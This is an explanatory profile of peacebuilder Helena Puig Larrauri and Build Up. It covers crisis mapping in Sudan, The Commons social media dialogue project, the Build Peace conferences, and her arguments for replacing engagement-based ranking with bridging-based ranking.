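# Helena Puig Larrauri: co-founder of Build Up and practitioner of digital peacebuilding

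## Who is Helena Puig Larrauri, and how did she come to work on technology and peace?

Helena Puig Larrauri is a Spanish peacebuilder who specialises in the role of digital technology in conflict. She co-founded the non-profit Build Up in 2014 and is now its strategy lead. Early in her career, mostly in Sudan, she used mobile phones and digital maps to help communities manage local disputes. Her later work deals with social media companies, whose algorithms, she argues, deepen hostility between groups. People concerned with algorithms and AI cite her mainly for that argument and for the Polarization Footprint, a measure of division on social media platforms. She is a fellow of Ashoka, an international network that supports social entrepreneurs, which likens the measure to a carbon footprint in *Meet Helena Puig*.

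Most public information about her life comes from profiles written by her or published by organisations she works with. Newspaper reports and her own articles fill some of the gaps and correct the profiles on one point.

### The ideas behind the work

Peacebuilding is non-violent work by civil society and institutions to reconcile groups and change the relationships and structures that lead to violence. Mediation is narrower, with a third party helping the sides in a conflict to negotiate. Puig Larrauri's approach is conflict transformation, which aims to change how people conduct a conflict, not to suppress it. She explains it with an example from Spain in 1964, when Franco's dictatorship celebrated "25 years of peace" and its opponents answered that they did not want the peace of the graveyard. According to Ashoka's *Helena Puig Larrauri* (2018), that answer still guides her. On Peace Talks'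 *Helena Puig Larrauri* page, she says that a peaceful society still has conflict, but everyone in it has a voice in negotiating what peace means.

Crisis mapping means putting reports of violence, damage or need on a digital map as events unfold. The reports may come from text messages, websites, social media or satellite images. Ushahidi, the software behind many such maps, began during Kenya's post-election violence of 2008 as a website where people could report incidents online or by phone.

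Describing her later work requires three other terms. Issue-based polarization is growing disagreement over questions such as tax or immigration. Affective polarization is growing dislike and distrust of people because of the group they belong to, and it can rise even when opinions on the issues barely change. Engagement-based ranking orders a social media feed by how likely users are to click, comment, share or keep watching.

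### From student politics to the Nuba Mountains

Puig Larrauri went to a United World school in Wales on a scholarship and then studied politics, philosophy and economics at Oxford, where she became president of the student union. Ashoka credits her with leading a campaign against introducing tuition fees at universities that had been free, and writes that the students influenced a very tight vote in Parliament.

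That account is imprecise, because universities already charged a standard fee, as *Fees battle continues* (Jupp, 2003) reported in the Oxford student newspaper *Cherwell*. The union was fighting "top-up" fees, a government plan to let each university set its own charge of up to £3,000 a year, which students would pay after graduating. Puig Larrauri confronted the education secretary, Charles Clarke, at a fringe meeting of the Labour Party conference, and her union began work with Cambridge's on a rival plan. *Mushy Fees*, also in *Cherwell*, reported that by January 2004 the Oxford union had published its alternative, which proposed higher income tax for the country's top earners and a grant of £5,000 a year for every student.

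The campaign lost by five votes, according to a National Union of Students statement on Indymedia UK's *No2fees* (2004) page, and fees went up. The Independent's *Government wins top-up fees vote* (2004) reported the result on 27 January. She was still president that April, when a student referendum on higher education backed reducing student numbers. Cherwell's *OUSU may ignore vote* (2004) reported that she agreed to change OUSU's policy to match, while a motion before its council would have let officials interpret the result.

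She also holds a master's degree in public policy (economics) from Princeton. In 2008 she joined the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) in Sudan as an intern, and by 2009 she was managing a peacebuilding programme in the Nuba Mountains. The mountains are in South Kordofan, a state that both sides fought over in the civil war between north and south. The 2005 peace agreement left the state in the north and promised its people a consultation on how they would be governed. According to Ashoka, she first used digital mapping during these years at the UN.

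### What mapping did for peacebuilders in Sudan

Her fullest account of this work is a chapter on Sudan and South Sudan in *New Technology and the Prevention of Violence and Conflict* by Letouzé, Meier and colleagues (2013). The International Peace Institute, a New York research organisation, produced the report with UNDP. The chapter's most developed case is UNDP's Crisis and Recovery Mapping and Analysis project, which started in 2007 and worked in six states of Sudan and ten states of what became South Sudan.

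The project's staff and local officials brought together about thirty people from across a community for two days. Participants drew maps and discussed what threatened their safety and livelihoods, both in focus groups and all together. Staff then entered each concern, with a category and a location, in desktop software that UNDP had built for the purpose. A state planning office could use the database to find villages where people reported both tension between groups and trouble getting water, and to compare what communities feared with conditions on the ground. Another UNDP programme adapted the workshop for places where two groups had just signed a local peace agreement. People from both sides sat in mixed groups and proposed projects to deal with the risks they agreed they shared.

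Puig Larrauri considered the meeting as important as the map. She and Anne Kahl, a conflict prevention specialist at UNDP, objected in *Technology for Peacebuilding* (Kahl and Puig Larrauri, 2013) that most data projects take information out of communities for policymakers to use elsewhere. They wrote that collecting data in Sudan had opened a local dialogue. Their evidence for this was a 2012 conference paper that Puig Larrauri had written with a colleague, so it is a practitioner's observation rather than an outside evaluation.

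The method also depended on a government that wanted to use it. In South Kordofan, UNDP trained the staff of a state body that convened local peace conferences, and together they designed an early-warning system. Communities would hold a mapping workshop each year, local peace committees would fill in regular surveys, and anyone could send a free text message about trouble. War returned to the state in June 2011. The governor received the plan early in 2012 and replied that conditions were not right. At the end of that year, the pilot had still not started. Puig Larrauri thought the system would probably have sped up the response to disputes under pre-war conditions, but this was never tested.

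### The Standby Task Force and a failed map

In 2010, while still with the UN, she co-founded the Standby Task Force, a network of online volunteers who built and filled live maps for organisations that lacked the staff to do it. She names herself as a co-founder in The New Modality's *Helena Puig Larrauri, Digital Peacebuilder* (2020), and the crisis mapper Patrick Meier also names her as one in *New information technologies and their impact on the humanitarian sector*. The group launched at that year's International Conference on Crisis Mapping and at one point had about 900 volunteers, according to the Standby Task Force's *Changing the World… One Map at a Time*.

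The Task Force's first live deployment was in Sudan, for the January 2011 referendum in which the south voted on independence. A US-based research institute ran a website, Sudan Vote Monitor, where observers and the public could report problems at the polls by text message, email or web form. Task Force volunteers placed the reports on a map and searched the media for more. The site mapped only 96 reports for the referendum, down from 218 during the national elections of April 2010, and about half of what was on the platform came from the volunteers' media searches.

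Puig Larrauri wrote up the reasons within weeks, in the Standby Task Force's *Connecting the crowd*. One was that the vote was quiet, but the organisers had also contacted Sudanese civil society groups and local media so late that both had already settled their plans. The public had only an international number to text. She argued that the crowd is always there, but someone has to connect it first. At that point she still wanted the project to continue because more votes were coming.

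In her 2013 chapter, she was harsher and judged the monitor mostly a failure. Two Sudanese organisations that observed the polls on paper gathered thousands of reports. The monitor received more than 500 in 2010, but its partners had too few people to put them all online. The authorities also blocked the website for two days during that election. She thought the worst problem was that the information never got back to anyone who could act on it, because most of the Sudanese groups that might have responded to violence did not work online.

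The Task Force went on to larger operations. An early tally in the Standby Task Force's *Standby Human Resources* lists 18 deployments, including six in conflicts and six after natural disasters. The longest, a map of the crisis in Libya in 2011, ran for about four weeks. *Mapping South Sudan*, by Pullman and Schelhorn, describes how volunteers working for the UN's humanitarian office collected more than 15,000 records on South Sudan in three days in July 2012. These figures show how much information volunteers could gather, but little about whether it changed what anybody did on the ground, the question that had come up in Sudan. By January 2021 the Standby Task Force had announced on its website that its board had voted unanimously to dissolve it.

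### Independent work and the lessons she drew

Puig Larrauri left the UN in 2011 and became an independent consultant on technology and peacebuilding. By 2013 she had projects in Sudan, Iraq, Libya, Cyprus, Macedonia and Romania, and a blog called *Let Them Talk*.

One of those projects applied almost all the lessons of the vote monitor. In Blue Nile, another Sudanese border state, farmers and nomadic herders were competing for land, and a false rumour about water or the timing of a migration could start a fight. In *Low tech adaptations for a community communications system*, Puig Larrauri (2012) described a month spent setting up an information service there for SUDIA, a Sudanese non-profit. The service was meant for the communities themselves rather than aid agencies or the government.

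Villagers would text a Sudanese number connected to a laptop, starting each message with the name of a place. A spreadsheet would match the name to the coordinates of more than 800 villages, and staff would add a topic and check the report. A message from a trusted reporter needed two supporting reports to be verified, while one from the general public needed four, from at least two different kinds of source. The project would share the information through regular text summaries to everyone who had sent a message, an hour-long call-in programme on local radio every two weeks, and visits by SUDIA's team to two communities a month to discuss what to do. The team had considered using Ushahidi for the whole process but chose to process messages offline because its internet connection was slow and unreliable.

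The design is sensible, and her chapter rated it highly. But SUDIA was still waiting for official permission to collect text messages when she wrote, and she was assessing a system she had helped to set up. Her other favourable case, an early-warning network in South Sudan, was already running. Her evidence for it was the decision to expand it from four states to nine, and success stories from Catholic Relief Services, the agency that supported it. In one encouraging example, Kenyan police used an alert to stop a cross-border cattle raid, though the account comes from the people running the scheme.

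What she concluded from Sudan was fairly modest. She found no evidence that crowdsourced warnings made governments respond to violence any faster. She saw more promise in local disputes, where a message could pass directly between communities without first climbing to an official in the capital. Speed mattered less than enthusiasts assumed: if nobody can respond at once, the effort is better spent on checking the information. And technology did best when it strengthened mediators, peace committees and radio stations that already existed, a point that USIP's *'Big Data,' Text Messages Can Aid, Not Drive Conflict Prevention* picked out in reporting on the study. (USIP, the United States Institute of Peace, also funded the Blue Nile project.)

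She also saw that people who want violence can flood a map with false reports or use mass text messages to stir up a fight, and that someone who reports an attack may become a target. The Blue Nile project tried to lower that last risk by asking about migration and peace activities instead of violent incidents. Kahl and Puig Larrauri warned that technologies are not neutral. They urged peacebuilders to check who can access a tool, whether it encourages people to act or only to click, and how easily someone could trace what users send before deciding to use it.

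### Posts outside Build Up

Puig Larrauri and three colleagues founded Build Up in 2014 and launched the Build Peace conference the same year. Ashoka elected her a fellow in 2018. In January 2026, Build Up's *Helena Puig Larrauri* page listed her as co-founder and strategy lead. In September 2026, Inclusive Peace's *Helena Puig Larrauri* page also listed her as a senior adviser to that organisation, which works to make peace processes more inclusive.

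In February 2020 Puig Larrauri told The New Modality that she sat on the boards of Public Sentiment and Elva Community Engagement. By then she had left the boards of the Standby Task Force, Impact Hub Barcelona and International Alert, a peacebuilding charity. By May 2026 she had also left Elva's board and joined that of Digital Peace Now, while keeping her seat at Public Sentiment, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Helena Puig Larrauri*. Some of these posts may have been advisory, since Peace Talks places her on boards of advisers at International Alert and the Task Force.

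The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, also lists her as an adviser on digital technologies to the UN's Mediation Support Unit. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Digital technologies and mediation in armed conflict*, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked that unit and a private mediation organisation in June 2018 to write a toolkit on digital technology for mediators. In *Mediating with and on technology*, Puig Larrauri (2024) called the toolkit foundational but thought events had challenged its framing, which asked mediators to weigh the risks and opportunities of otherwise neutral tools. Since then, she wrote, misinformation, hate speech and polarization on digital platforms had begun to affect mediators' work directly, and some organisations had come to see the platforms as places where conflict happens and mediators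 might have to step in.

Her emphasis had also changed. Peacebuilders could manage most of the risks she and Kahl listed in 2013 by choosing the right tool and using it carefully. By 2024, her main concern was the design of the platforms, which the companies controlled and peacebuilders could not fix by taking more care.

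## What have Build Up and the Build Peace conference done?

Build Up helps local groups use digital tools, film and art to bring more people into peace processes. It also runs its own projects against polarization on social media. The organisation grew out of the Build Peace conference. Puig Larrauri told the website Peace is Sexy that her experiments with technology in Sudan led to the conference "and eventually Build Up".

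### Founders, money and partners

Four people organised the first Build Peace conference in April 2014. A post on the blog of the MIT Center for Civic Media (2014) names three of them as Helena, Jen and Michaela. Jen is Jennifer Gaskell, who co-founded Build Up while researching technology and peacebuilding for a doctorate at Southampton, according to WorldPop's *Dr Jennifer Gaskell* page. Michaela is Michaela Ledesma, an American peacebuilder. Build Up's *Michaela Ledesma* page gives her title as co-founder and "peacebuilding chaplain". The fourth organiser wrote the MIT post and was probably the last of Puig Larrauri's three co-founders.

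Puig Larrauri was Build Up's managing director in September 2017 and its co-director by February 2020. She is now strategy lead and, according to Build Up, concentrates on strategy, participatory methods and the digital causes of conflict. The newer title fits Build Up's description of itself as a non-hierarchical collective. The core team shares ownership and financial risk, and Build Up sets salaries by need instead of seniority or location.

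She and each local partner raise the money for a project together. She and her colleagues also earn part of their salaries as consultants to the UN and to Interpeace, an international peacebuilding organisation. Ashoka says this work also brings credibility and contacts with local groups. Build Up therefore depends partly on the kind of large institution whose top-down approach it wants to change.

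Build Up finds partners by putting out an open international call, which by 2018 drew more than 350 applications a year, and by taking on local groups that already work with Interpeace, the UN or the British Council. In both cases it looks for people with some connection to a peace process. Build Up and its partners study the conflict together, write down how they expect their work to change it, and pick a point where something new might help.

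### Films from the Sudan border and five projects with Syrians

On the border between Sudan and South Sudan, Build Up taught women to make films to share their views on cross-border agreements. The first screening was in Majok. Ashoka writes that the films made a strong impression there and brought the community together around a shared story. It also reports that international donors working in the area later saw the films and set new programme priorities as a direct result.

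Ashoka doesn't name the donors or the priorities, so it is hard to judge how much changed. But the project avoided the worst fault Puig Larrauri had found in the Sudan Vote Monitor, because what the women said reached people who could act on it.

By 2018 she was also co-leading five projects with ten Syrians. One used a Facebook Messenger bot, a program that answers messages automatically, to match job seekers with work in areas where many displaced people lived. Another combined a bot with animated films to promote non-violence. The third was an online television channel, run by young people, that challenged stereotypes between Syrian communities. The fourth was a digital game that taught children artistic skills and the idea of peaceful coexistence. The fifth was an interactive map of memories of places in Syria, meant to show the country as more than a war zone.

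These projects were still under way when Ashoka described them, and it does not report how many people used them or what users thought afterwards. Some of the work continued in another form when a former fellow, now on Build Up's staff, founded Bebasata, an enterprise that uses animation to start conversations about peace in Syria.

According to Ashoka's profile, Build Up involved residents of Medellín, Colombia, in deciding how the city should spend money on peace-related projects. The city council then adopted the process for regular use, which is the clearest institutional result in the profile.

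### The Commons: from bots to human facilitators

The Commons applied Build Up's approach in the United States, which had no formal peace process to widen. Its premise was that most Americans were being polarized, often without noticing, rather than driving polarization themselves. In Ashoka's *Engage With The Signal*, Puig Larrauri argued that removing hate speech without addressing its causes only hides a sign that society is sick. She wanted to talk to the people being drawn in by hostile hashtags and accounts.

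Her first idea for doing this at scale was to use bots. In September 2017, Build Up and the charity International Alert invited the public to build Twitter bots that would spread messages for the International Day of Peace. The idea came from an article on how the Trump campaign had used bots to make topics look more popular than they were. *Social Media Bots for Peace* (Landl, 2019) recounts that Sanjana Hattotuwa, a Sri Lankan specialist in technology and peace, warned her that opponents could easily hijack such a campaign. She accepted this, but worried more about how easily amplifying a message could become faking public support for it.

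The Commons was meant to engage people more deeply. In the pilot that autumn, a bot made the first contact and trained volunteers took over the conversation. Ashoka reports that people replied to 10% of more than 1,400 automated prompts, and that half of those who replied had longer conversations. That comes to about 140 replies and 70 longer conversations.

Those figures show that some strangers will answer a bot and keep talking, but without a comparison group they cannot establish that the conversation changed anyone. The people who answered may have been more open to begin with, and political events could have changed their behaviour over the same weeks.

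Build Up dropped much of the automated posting for the larger version in 2019, which the Omidyar Network funded. Build Up's *The Commons* (2020), an internal evaluation, attributes this decision to lessons from the pilot and to changes in how Twitter and Facebook let outside software connect to them. Software still found people to contact, but eight facilitators from across the country now wrote to them. The facilitators spanned the political spectrum except for its extremes.

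On Twitter, the team rated the ideology of influential political accounts on a scale from 1 to 5. It then looked for ordinary users who followed and retweeted those accounts, had between 20 and 5,000 followers, and had recently used a divisive hashtag. The software randomly assigned these users either to a facilitator or to a control group that nobody contacted. Facilitators replied to the tweet that had brought the user to the team's attention, usually with a question, and continued only if the user answered.

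On Facebook, the team instead paid about $50 to show a post for a week in politically divided or contrasting counties. In each post, the team called a topic divisive and asked readers a question about it. Facilitators answered every comment.

| Result, April to November 2019 | Twitter | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | 4,161 tweets | 111 paid posts |
| Conversations | 1,064 | 1,058 |
| Average length in replies or comments | 8.1 | 4.7 |
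| Cost per conversation | $4.70 | $9.68 |
| Ended with an invitation to take further action | 709 | 367 |
| Person stopped responding | 262 | 291 |

About a quarter of the first tweets led to a conversation, a much higher rate than in the pilot. Human facilitators may explain some of the improvement, but the targeting had also changed. Build Up had planned 6,000 to 7,000 conversations and reached 2,122, about a third of that. Technical problems took up many weeks, and each facilitator managed at most 25 to 30 conversations a week instead of the expected 40.

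Build Up writes that its prompts reached about 500,000 people, but that figure is the total of Facebook views and an estimate of Twitter views, and one person can account for several views. The reported costs include facilitators' wages and, on Facebook, advertising, but not the software or the rest of the staff.

### Did The Commons change anyone?

The 2019 evidence is better than the pilot's because it includes a Twitter control group. Build Up mapped which users retweeted which political accounts, and an algorithm sorted the network into five clusters: one on the right, two in the centre and centre-left, and two on the left, around Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The team then compared retweets before and after the fifth of its six rounds of conversations. It treated a retweet as an endorsement, so more retweets across clusters would suggest less polarization.

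Users whom facilitators had contacted retweeted less within most clusters and more between most clusters, while the control group did the opposite. The Ocasio-Cortez cluster was the exception, as its members retweeted each other more after contact and most other clusters less. The sharpest change was in retweets between them and the right. Build Up thought outside events had made her name a focus of conflict during those weeks.

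Random assignment is a strength, as is including people who never answered the first tweet. But Build Up published no significance test and no figures for the size of the change, and the result comes from a single two-week round. Retweets also measure whom people endorse, not how much they dislike the other side.

Build Up overstates the results of another comparison. Its summary says the effect was clearest among people who stayed in a conversation until a facilitator invited them to take action. But in the detailed analysis, only just over half of the pairings showed these people retweeting across clusters more than those who had dropped out. In most clusters, they also retweeted their own side more. Build Up did not randomly assign people to stay or leave.

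On Facebook, privacy rules prevented the team from following individuals, so it posted a survey in the conversation threads, and 26 people answered. Sixteen said the conversation was more positive than their other social media conversations about sensitive topics, and six said they had changed how they engaged with people. Build Up attached no significance to these numbers.

The evaluation is more useful as a guide to running such conversations. Hashtags about politics in general worked better than those about single issues, and provocative posts drew more comments but worse conversations. Facilitators had more success when they revealed some of their own views than when they posed as neutral. Some people backed away if facilitators explained their role in the project too early. Delaying the explanation is awkward for a project that depends on trust, although one man who had flagged a facilitator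 as a pro-Trump troll was "fascinated" once he heard it.

The political right was harder to engage at first. In *Polarisation and Peacebuilding Strategy*, Puig Larrauri told Laurenson that Build Up had not come out of a conservative community and had to work harder to find suitable facilitators. She also found that conservatives responded better to "civility" than to "polarisation", a word they associated with liberals.

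Build Up concluded that the model had an impact at a reasonable cost and could grow, and it sought funding for at least 20,000 conversations around the 2020 election. Its evidence justified a larger trial but did not establish whether the conversations reduced polarization. Facilitators' time was also a practical limit, since one facilitator holding 30 conversations a week would need almost 13 years to reach 20,000.

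### Maskani: the Kenyan adaptation

Six public universities in western Kenya adapted the project in 2020 and 2021 with Build Up and a research centre at Rongo University. The biggest change was that about sixty students worked on their own social media feeds and among their own contacts, whereas the American facilitators had approached strangers. The students dealt with politics, ethnicity and Covid-19 ahead of Kenya's 2022 election.

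Each university had a WhatsApp group with weekly exercises, and the students met on Zoom every month, according to Kujenga Amani, a peacebuilding site of the Social Science Research Council. In one exercise they traced hashtags to their origin. They found that #Ruai, used in 2020 in a bitter dispute over demolitions in Nairobi, was first used in 2009 by a woman saying she was going to a place called Ruai. In another exercise they devised positive hashtags to answer hostile ones, which was harder because the hostile ones drew much stronger reactions. One suggested reply to a hashtag accusing William Ruto of betraying Uhuru Kenyatta was another accusation, that Kenyatta had betrayed Kenyans.

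The students also met hostile audiences, and some had no inspiring stories of their own to share. They learned that social media rewards negative news. Puig Larrauri now makes a similar argument about platform design.

Kujenga Amani gives no measure of whether Maskani reduced hostility, but points to its influence. A 2023 UNDP-supported review of Kenya's digital peacebuilding adopted Maskani's method. This is a weaker outside endorsement than it sounds, because one of the review's authors, Fredrick Ogenga, belongs to the Rongo centre that helped run Maskani, and another, Allan Cheboi, now works for Build Up.

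### Build Peace, from MIT to Waterloo

The first Build Peace conference brought more than 250 people from over 30 countries to the MIT Media Lab on 4 and 5 April 2014. Build Peace organised it around four uses of technology for peacebuilders: providing information, helping people communicate, letting them learn through games, and connecting them in networks. The organisers treated technology as a set of tools, as Puig Larrauri did in her work in Sudan.

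The 2015 conference focused on who was using the tools and for whose benefit. It took place in Nicosia, the divided capital of Cyprus, with venues in both the Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot communities. The conference was in Zurich in 2016 and in Bogotá in 2017, a year after Colombian voters rejected a peace agreement in a referendum. In Bogotá, more than 350 people from over 40 countries discussed how citizens could take part in such agreements, according to Build Peace.

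In Bogotá, Build Up and the development company Creative Associates also ran a workshop on social media and automation for peacebuilding, while the Commons pilot was under way. This is the earliest clear sign of automated systems as a topic in their own right, though the emphasis was still on how peacebuilders could use them. By the Nairobi edition in December 2023, the speakers included eight members of the Council on Technology and Social Cohesion, which campaigns for changes to platform design.

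In between, Build Peace's *Archives* page lists Belfast (2018), San Diego and Tijuana on either side of the US–Mexico border (2019), an online edition linked to Cape Town (2020), and Chemnitz in Germany (2022). After Nairobi, the conference went to Antipolo in the Philippines in 2024. The 2025 edition was held in Puig Larrauri's own country, in Santa Coloma de Gramenet, next to Barcelona. Build Up organised it with the International Catalan Institute for Peace (ICIP), a public research institute that also published an essay of hers that year.

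The Build Peace organisers chose Waterloo, Canada, and the theme "Enabling Encounters" for the conference on 13–15 November 2026. They partnered with a peace centre at Conrad Grebel University College. Build Peace calls this the thirteenth annual conference, although its archive has no entry for 2021.

The conference has lasted for years and been held in different places. Its effects are harder to judge, because attendance figures and more than 200 recorded talks do not show what people did when they got home.

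### The Council on Technology and Social Cohesion

The Council brings peacebuilders together with people who design technology. It began as a working group in 2020 and launched with a conference in San Francisco in February 2023. Its co-chairs that year were Lisa Schirch, a peace scholar at the University of Notre Dame; Lena Slachmuijlder of the peacebuilding organisation Search for Common Ground; and Ravi Iyer of the University of Southern California, who used to work at Meta.

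They argue that platforms put too much effort into removing harmful posts and too little into changing the designs that reward people for writing them. *Toward Prosocial Tech Design Governance* (Schirch, Slachmuijlder and Iyer, 2023) cites estimates that Facebook removes only 3 to 5% of hate speech in the United States. It also argues that moderation is itself divisive because it will always affect some political voices more than others.

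Schirch (2025) sets out the Council's detailed demands in a policy plan, *Blueprint on Prosocial Tech Design Governance*. She wants minimum design standards for every platform, like a building code, and a certificate for those that go further. Large platforms would have to open up to "middleware", outside services that sit between users and the platform and give users more control over their data. Independent auditors and researchers would get access to platforms and protection against company lawsuits. To change incentives, she proposes stronger competition law, public money for alternatives, and liability or taxes for the social harm that a design causes.

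Schirch also warns that authoritarian governments could use design rules to suppress dissent, and that the people who decide what counts as "prosocial" may impose the values of the dominant culture. To address these risks, the plan mainly calls for clear standards and open debate, which would be least available in the countries where the risks are greatest.

The 2025 plan lists Build Up as a founding member of the Council, although *A Roadmap for Collaboration on Technology and Social Cohesion* (Schirch, 2023) does not include it among the seven organisations in the original working group. Puig Larrauri does not run the Council, but the plan acknowledges her as one of ten contributors and draws on her proposal to tax platforms for the polarization they produce.

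The Council also gives Build Up's work a wider audience. In *AI*, an autumn 2025 post in Tech and Social Cohesion's newsletter, Slachmuijlder praised Mersal, a consultation that Build Up designed for Sudan during the current war. Mersal gathers people's views mainly through automated WhatsApp conversations, and a Sudanese steering committee with members from different backgrounds guides it. Slachmuijlder wrote that it had reached thousands of people across political, social and gender divides, but did not say whether any negotiator had used their views.

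## What does she want changed in ranking algorithms and in AI?

Puig Larrauri wants social media companies to stop giving divisive posts larger audiences just because people react to them. She would rather they promote posts that opposing groups both value. Her main demand for AI is that it help people deliberate without replacing them.

### From dialogue on platforms to their design

The Commons tried to improve conversations on platforms that worked against it. Puig Larrauri and Maude Morrison of the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, looked at the platforms themselves in *Understanding Digital Conflict Drivers* (2022). They argued that technology shapes what people see and whom they meet even when nobody means harm.

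They reworked Puig Larrauri and Kahl's 2013 framework, on what technology can do for peacebuilders, to explain how technology drives conflict. People create divisive content, data helps them target those most likely to respond, and online networks then push groups further apart. This pattern predates the internet. Before the Rwandan genocide, radio stations aimed hate speech at particular communities.

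The chapter arranges these problems in a pyramid. Hate speech and recruitment by violent groups are at the visible tip, with organised disinformation just below. Misinformation, algorithms that profile users, and affective polarization come next, and the ways people communicate and live together are at the base. Most responses dealt with the tip, and Puig Larrauri and Morrison thought that removing hate speech often just moved it somewhere harder to find.

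In 2022, they listed redesigning algorithms as one of many responses, alongside The Commons, media literacy courses and codes of conduct for parties in elections. The redesigns they described were other researchers' ideas. A year later, redesign was her central proposal.

### The case against ranking by engagement

She made that case in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written with Ravi Iyer and Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. They apply conflict transformation to social media. They think conflict becomes destructive when people come to see their opponents as enemies to destroy rather than adversaries with a right to argue. They want platforms to reward constructive conflict over destructive conflict, without deciding who is right.

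This change in how people see each other happens long before any violence. Positions harden, specific complaints turn into claims about what the other group is like, and moderates lose influence. A platform that waits for incitement acts late, so the essay proposes affective polarization as a reasonable first thing to measure and reduce.

They argue that engagement-based ranking makes it worse, because people comment on and share posts that anger them. Those posts then reach more people, and publishers and politicians learn to write more of them. In 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that his company's most divisive content was spreading furthest. He blamed a change that gave more weight to comments and reshares. Ben Sasse, then a US senator, reported that celebrities who tried to stop provoking outrage went back to it when their audiences shrank.

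The essay's central evidence comes from Facebook, which stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political content. Visits fell by only 0.18%, while "anger" reactions fell by more than 50%. Bullying, inaccurate information and graphic content also declined. When Facebook moved away from engagement-based ranking for health content, misinformation fell by 12% and negative interactions by 7%.

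These figures reached the public through leaks and press reports, so outsiders know little about how Facebook ran the tests. An angry reaction to a post is also a poor measure of how someone feels about another group, and angry reactions may have fallen partly because users saw less political content. Still, the tiny fall in visits suggests that a company can weaken the incentive to provoke people without losing much business.

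The three argue that moderation cannot achieve the same thing because it reaches only posts that break a rule, and much of the speech that precedes violence breaks none. Reports of crime or calls to protect children can spread fear of a whole group, but a platform cannot ban them without also banning things people need to say. Companies also moderate some languages better than others, so they are likely to treat one side of a conflict more harshly. The three accept that stricter moderation may be necessary when violence is at its height.

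### Why she no longer blames filter bubbles

The essay corrects an important claim in the chapter, where Puig Larrauri and Morrison had written that algorithms show people mostly what they already agree with and lead them towards extremes. They used the story of Caleb Cain, who described how YouTube's recommendations drew him into the far right, and cited proposals to break "filter bubbles" by showing users more varied content.

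By 2023, Puig Larrauri and her co-authors thought filter bubbles were probably not driving polarization for most people. Research had found that social media gives most users a wider range of information than they would otherwise get. Several studies that found a YouTube "rabbit hole" had used bots that clicked at random, which real people don't do. Showing people more opposing views had little effect on polarization in some experiments and increased it in another. Contact between groups tends to help when people meet as equals with a common goal, which rarely happens in an argument under a post. They allowed for exceptions such as Cain, since studies of average users can miss the few who become extremists.

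If the problem is which posts attract an audience, rather than bubbles, platforms may not solve it by simply mixing up people's feeds, because showing more posts from the other side could just mean showing more of its most provocative ones.

The main evidence against the essay comes from experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Researchers working with Meta gave some users a chronological feed and showed others fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of the changes had a detectable effect on polarization. Puig Larrauri and her co-authors answer that the experiments measured short-term effects on average individuals. Someone with a calmer feed still lives among politicians, publishers and friends who respond to the incentives of the old feed. In South Sudan, hate speech from Facebook reached fighters who had no internet access.

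That is a reasonable answer, but it also means that most tests researchers can run couldn't disprove their theory. To test it properly, a platform would have to change its ranking for a whole country or region and then check whether public figures wrote differently.

### Six changes to platforms

The essay proposes six strategies:

1. Give less weight to comments, shares and time spent when ranking sensitive topics.
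2. Collect better feedback, through surveys or new buttons. In one lab experiment, people were more willing to "respect" than to "like" a post they disagreed with.
3. Make it harder for new or untrusted accounts to reach large numbers of strangers. WhatsApp greatly reduced the spread of inflammatory rumours by limiting how many groups a user could forward a message to at once.
4. Give a higher rank to posts that appeal across divides.
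5. Show people messages designed to reduce hostility. In a large US test of 25 short online exercises, 23 improved attitudes between political groups.
6. Support peacebuilders who talk to users directly, as The Commons did, and give them technical access to the platform.

According to the essay, the first has the most evidence behind it. All six need a way to tell whether a conflict is becoming more constructive, which counts of deleted posts cannot show. The three want public measures that are agreed with people outside the companies and draw on surveys as well as platform activity.

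### How bridging-based ranking works

The fourth strategy is bridging-based ranking, which ranks content higher when people who usually disagree both respond well to it. In a hypothetical example, a district has 800 farmers and 200 herders, and either of two posts could go at the top of the local feed.

| | "The herders are stealing our water" | "The well reopens on Friday, and here is the rota" |
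|---|---|---|
| Farmers who approve | 240 (30%) | 160 (20%) |
| Herders who approve | 2 (1%) | 50 (25%) |
| Angry comments | 158 | 0 |
| Total reactions | 400 | 210 |
| Lower of the two approval rates | 1% | 20% |

Engagement-based ranking puts the accusation first because it has almost twice as many reactions. A simple bridging rule scores each post by its approval rate in the group that likes it less, so the post about the well ranks first, with a score of 20% compared with 1% for the accusation.

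On X, Community Notes lets users add context to misleading posts. Its algorithm estimates how much of a note's support comes from shared politics and shows the note only if it still rates highly without that support. In ICIP's *Bridging Algorithms as Practical Tools for Depolarisation*, Luke Thorburn, a researcher at King's College London, describes how the Alliance for Middle East Peace used bridging in online dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The peacebuilders arrived at five demands to world leaders, each with more than 90% support on both sides. They were already committed to peace, so the result is weak evidence of how much agreement a platform would find among its ordinary users. Community Notes, which is open to a much wider public, displays fewer than 10% of the notes people write.

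Bridging can also favour bland content. Thorburn points out that people agree more easily on vague hopes for harmony than on the exact wording of a peace agreement. On a social media feed, the top-ranked post might be a puppy video.

A more serious objection is that bridging may favour majority views, since a post needs broad approval to rise. The usual reply is that the algorithm measures support within each group, so a large group cannot outvote a small one. In the example, the accusation ranks lower even though it has more approvals in total, 242 against 210.

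But the same rule gives each group a veto. Suppose the herders post that farmers have illegally fenced off a grazing route, and 90% of herders approve but only 5% of farmers do. The post scores 5% and ranks low, even if the complaint is true. Two large groups could also share a prejudice against a third group that the algorithm doesn't recognise. Platforms could reduce the problem by also showing a representative range of opinions and how much support each opinion has in each group, as the online discussion tool Polis does. Puig Larrauri and her co-authors accept that conflict is sometimes necessary for justice, so by their own standard bridging should be only one part of a ranking system.

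### What field experiments have found

Two later experiments tested whether changing a feed can reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans. The first, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), used a browser extension to reorder volunteers' X feeds during the 2024 US election campaign. *Science* published the study in November 2025. A language model picked out political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. For a week, the extension pushed these posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

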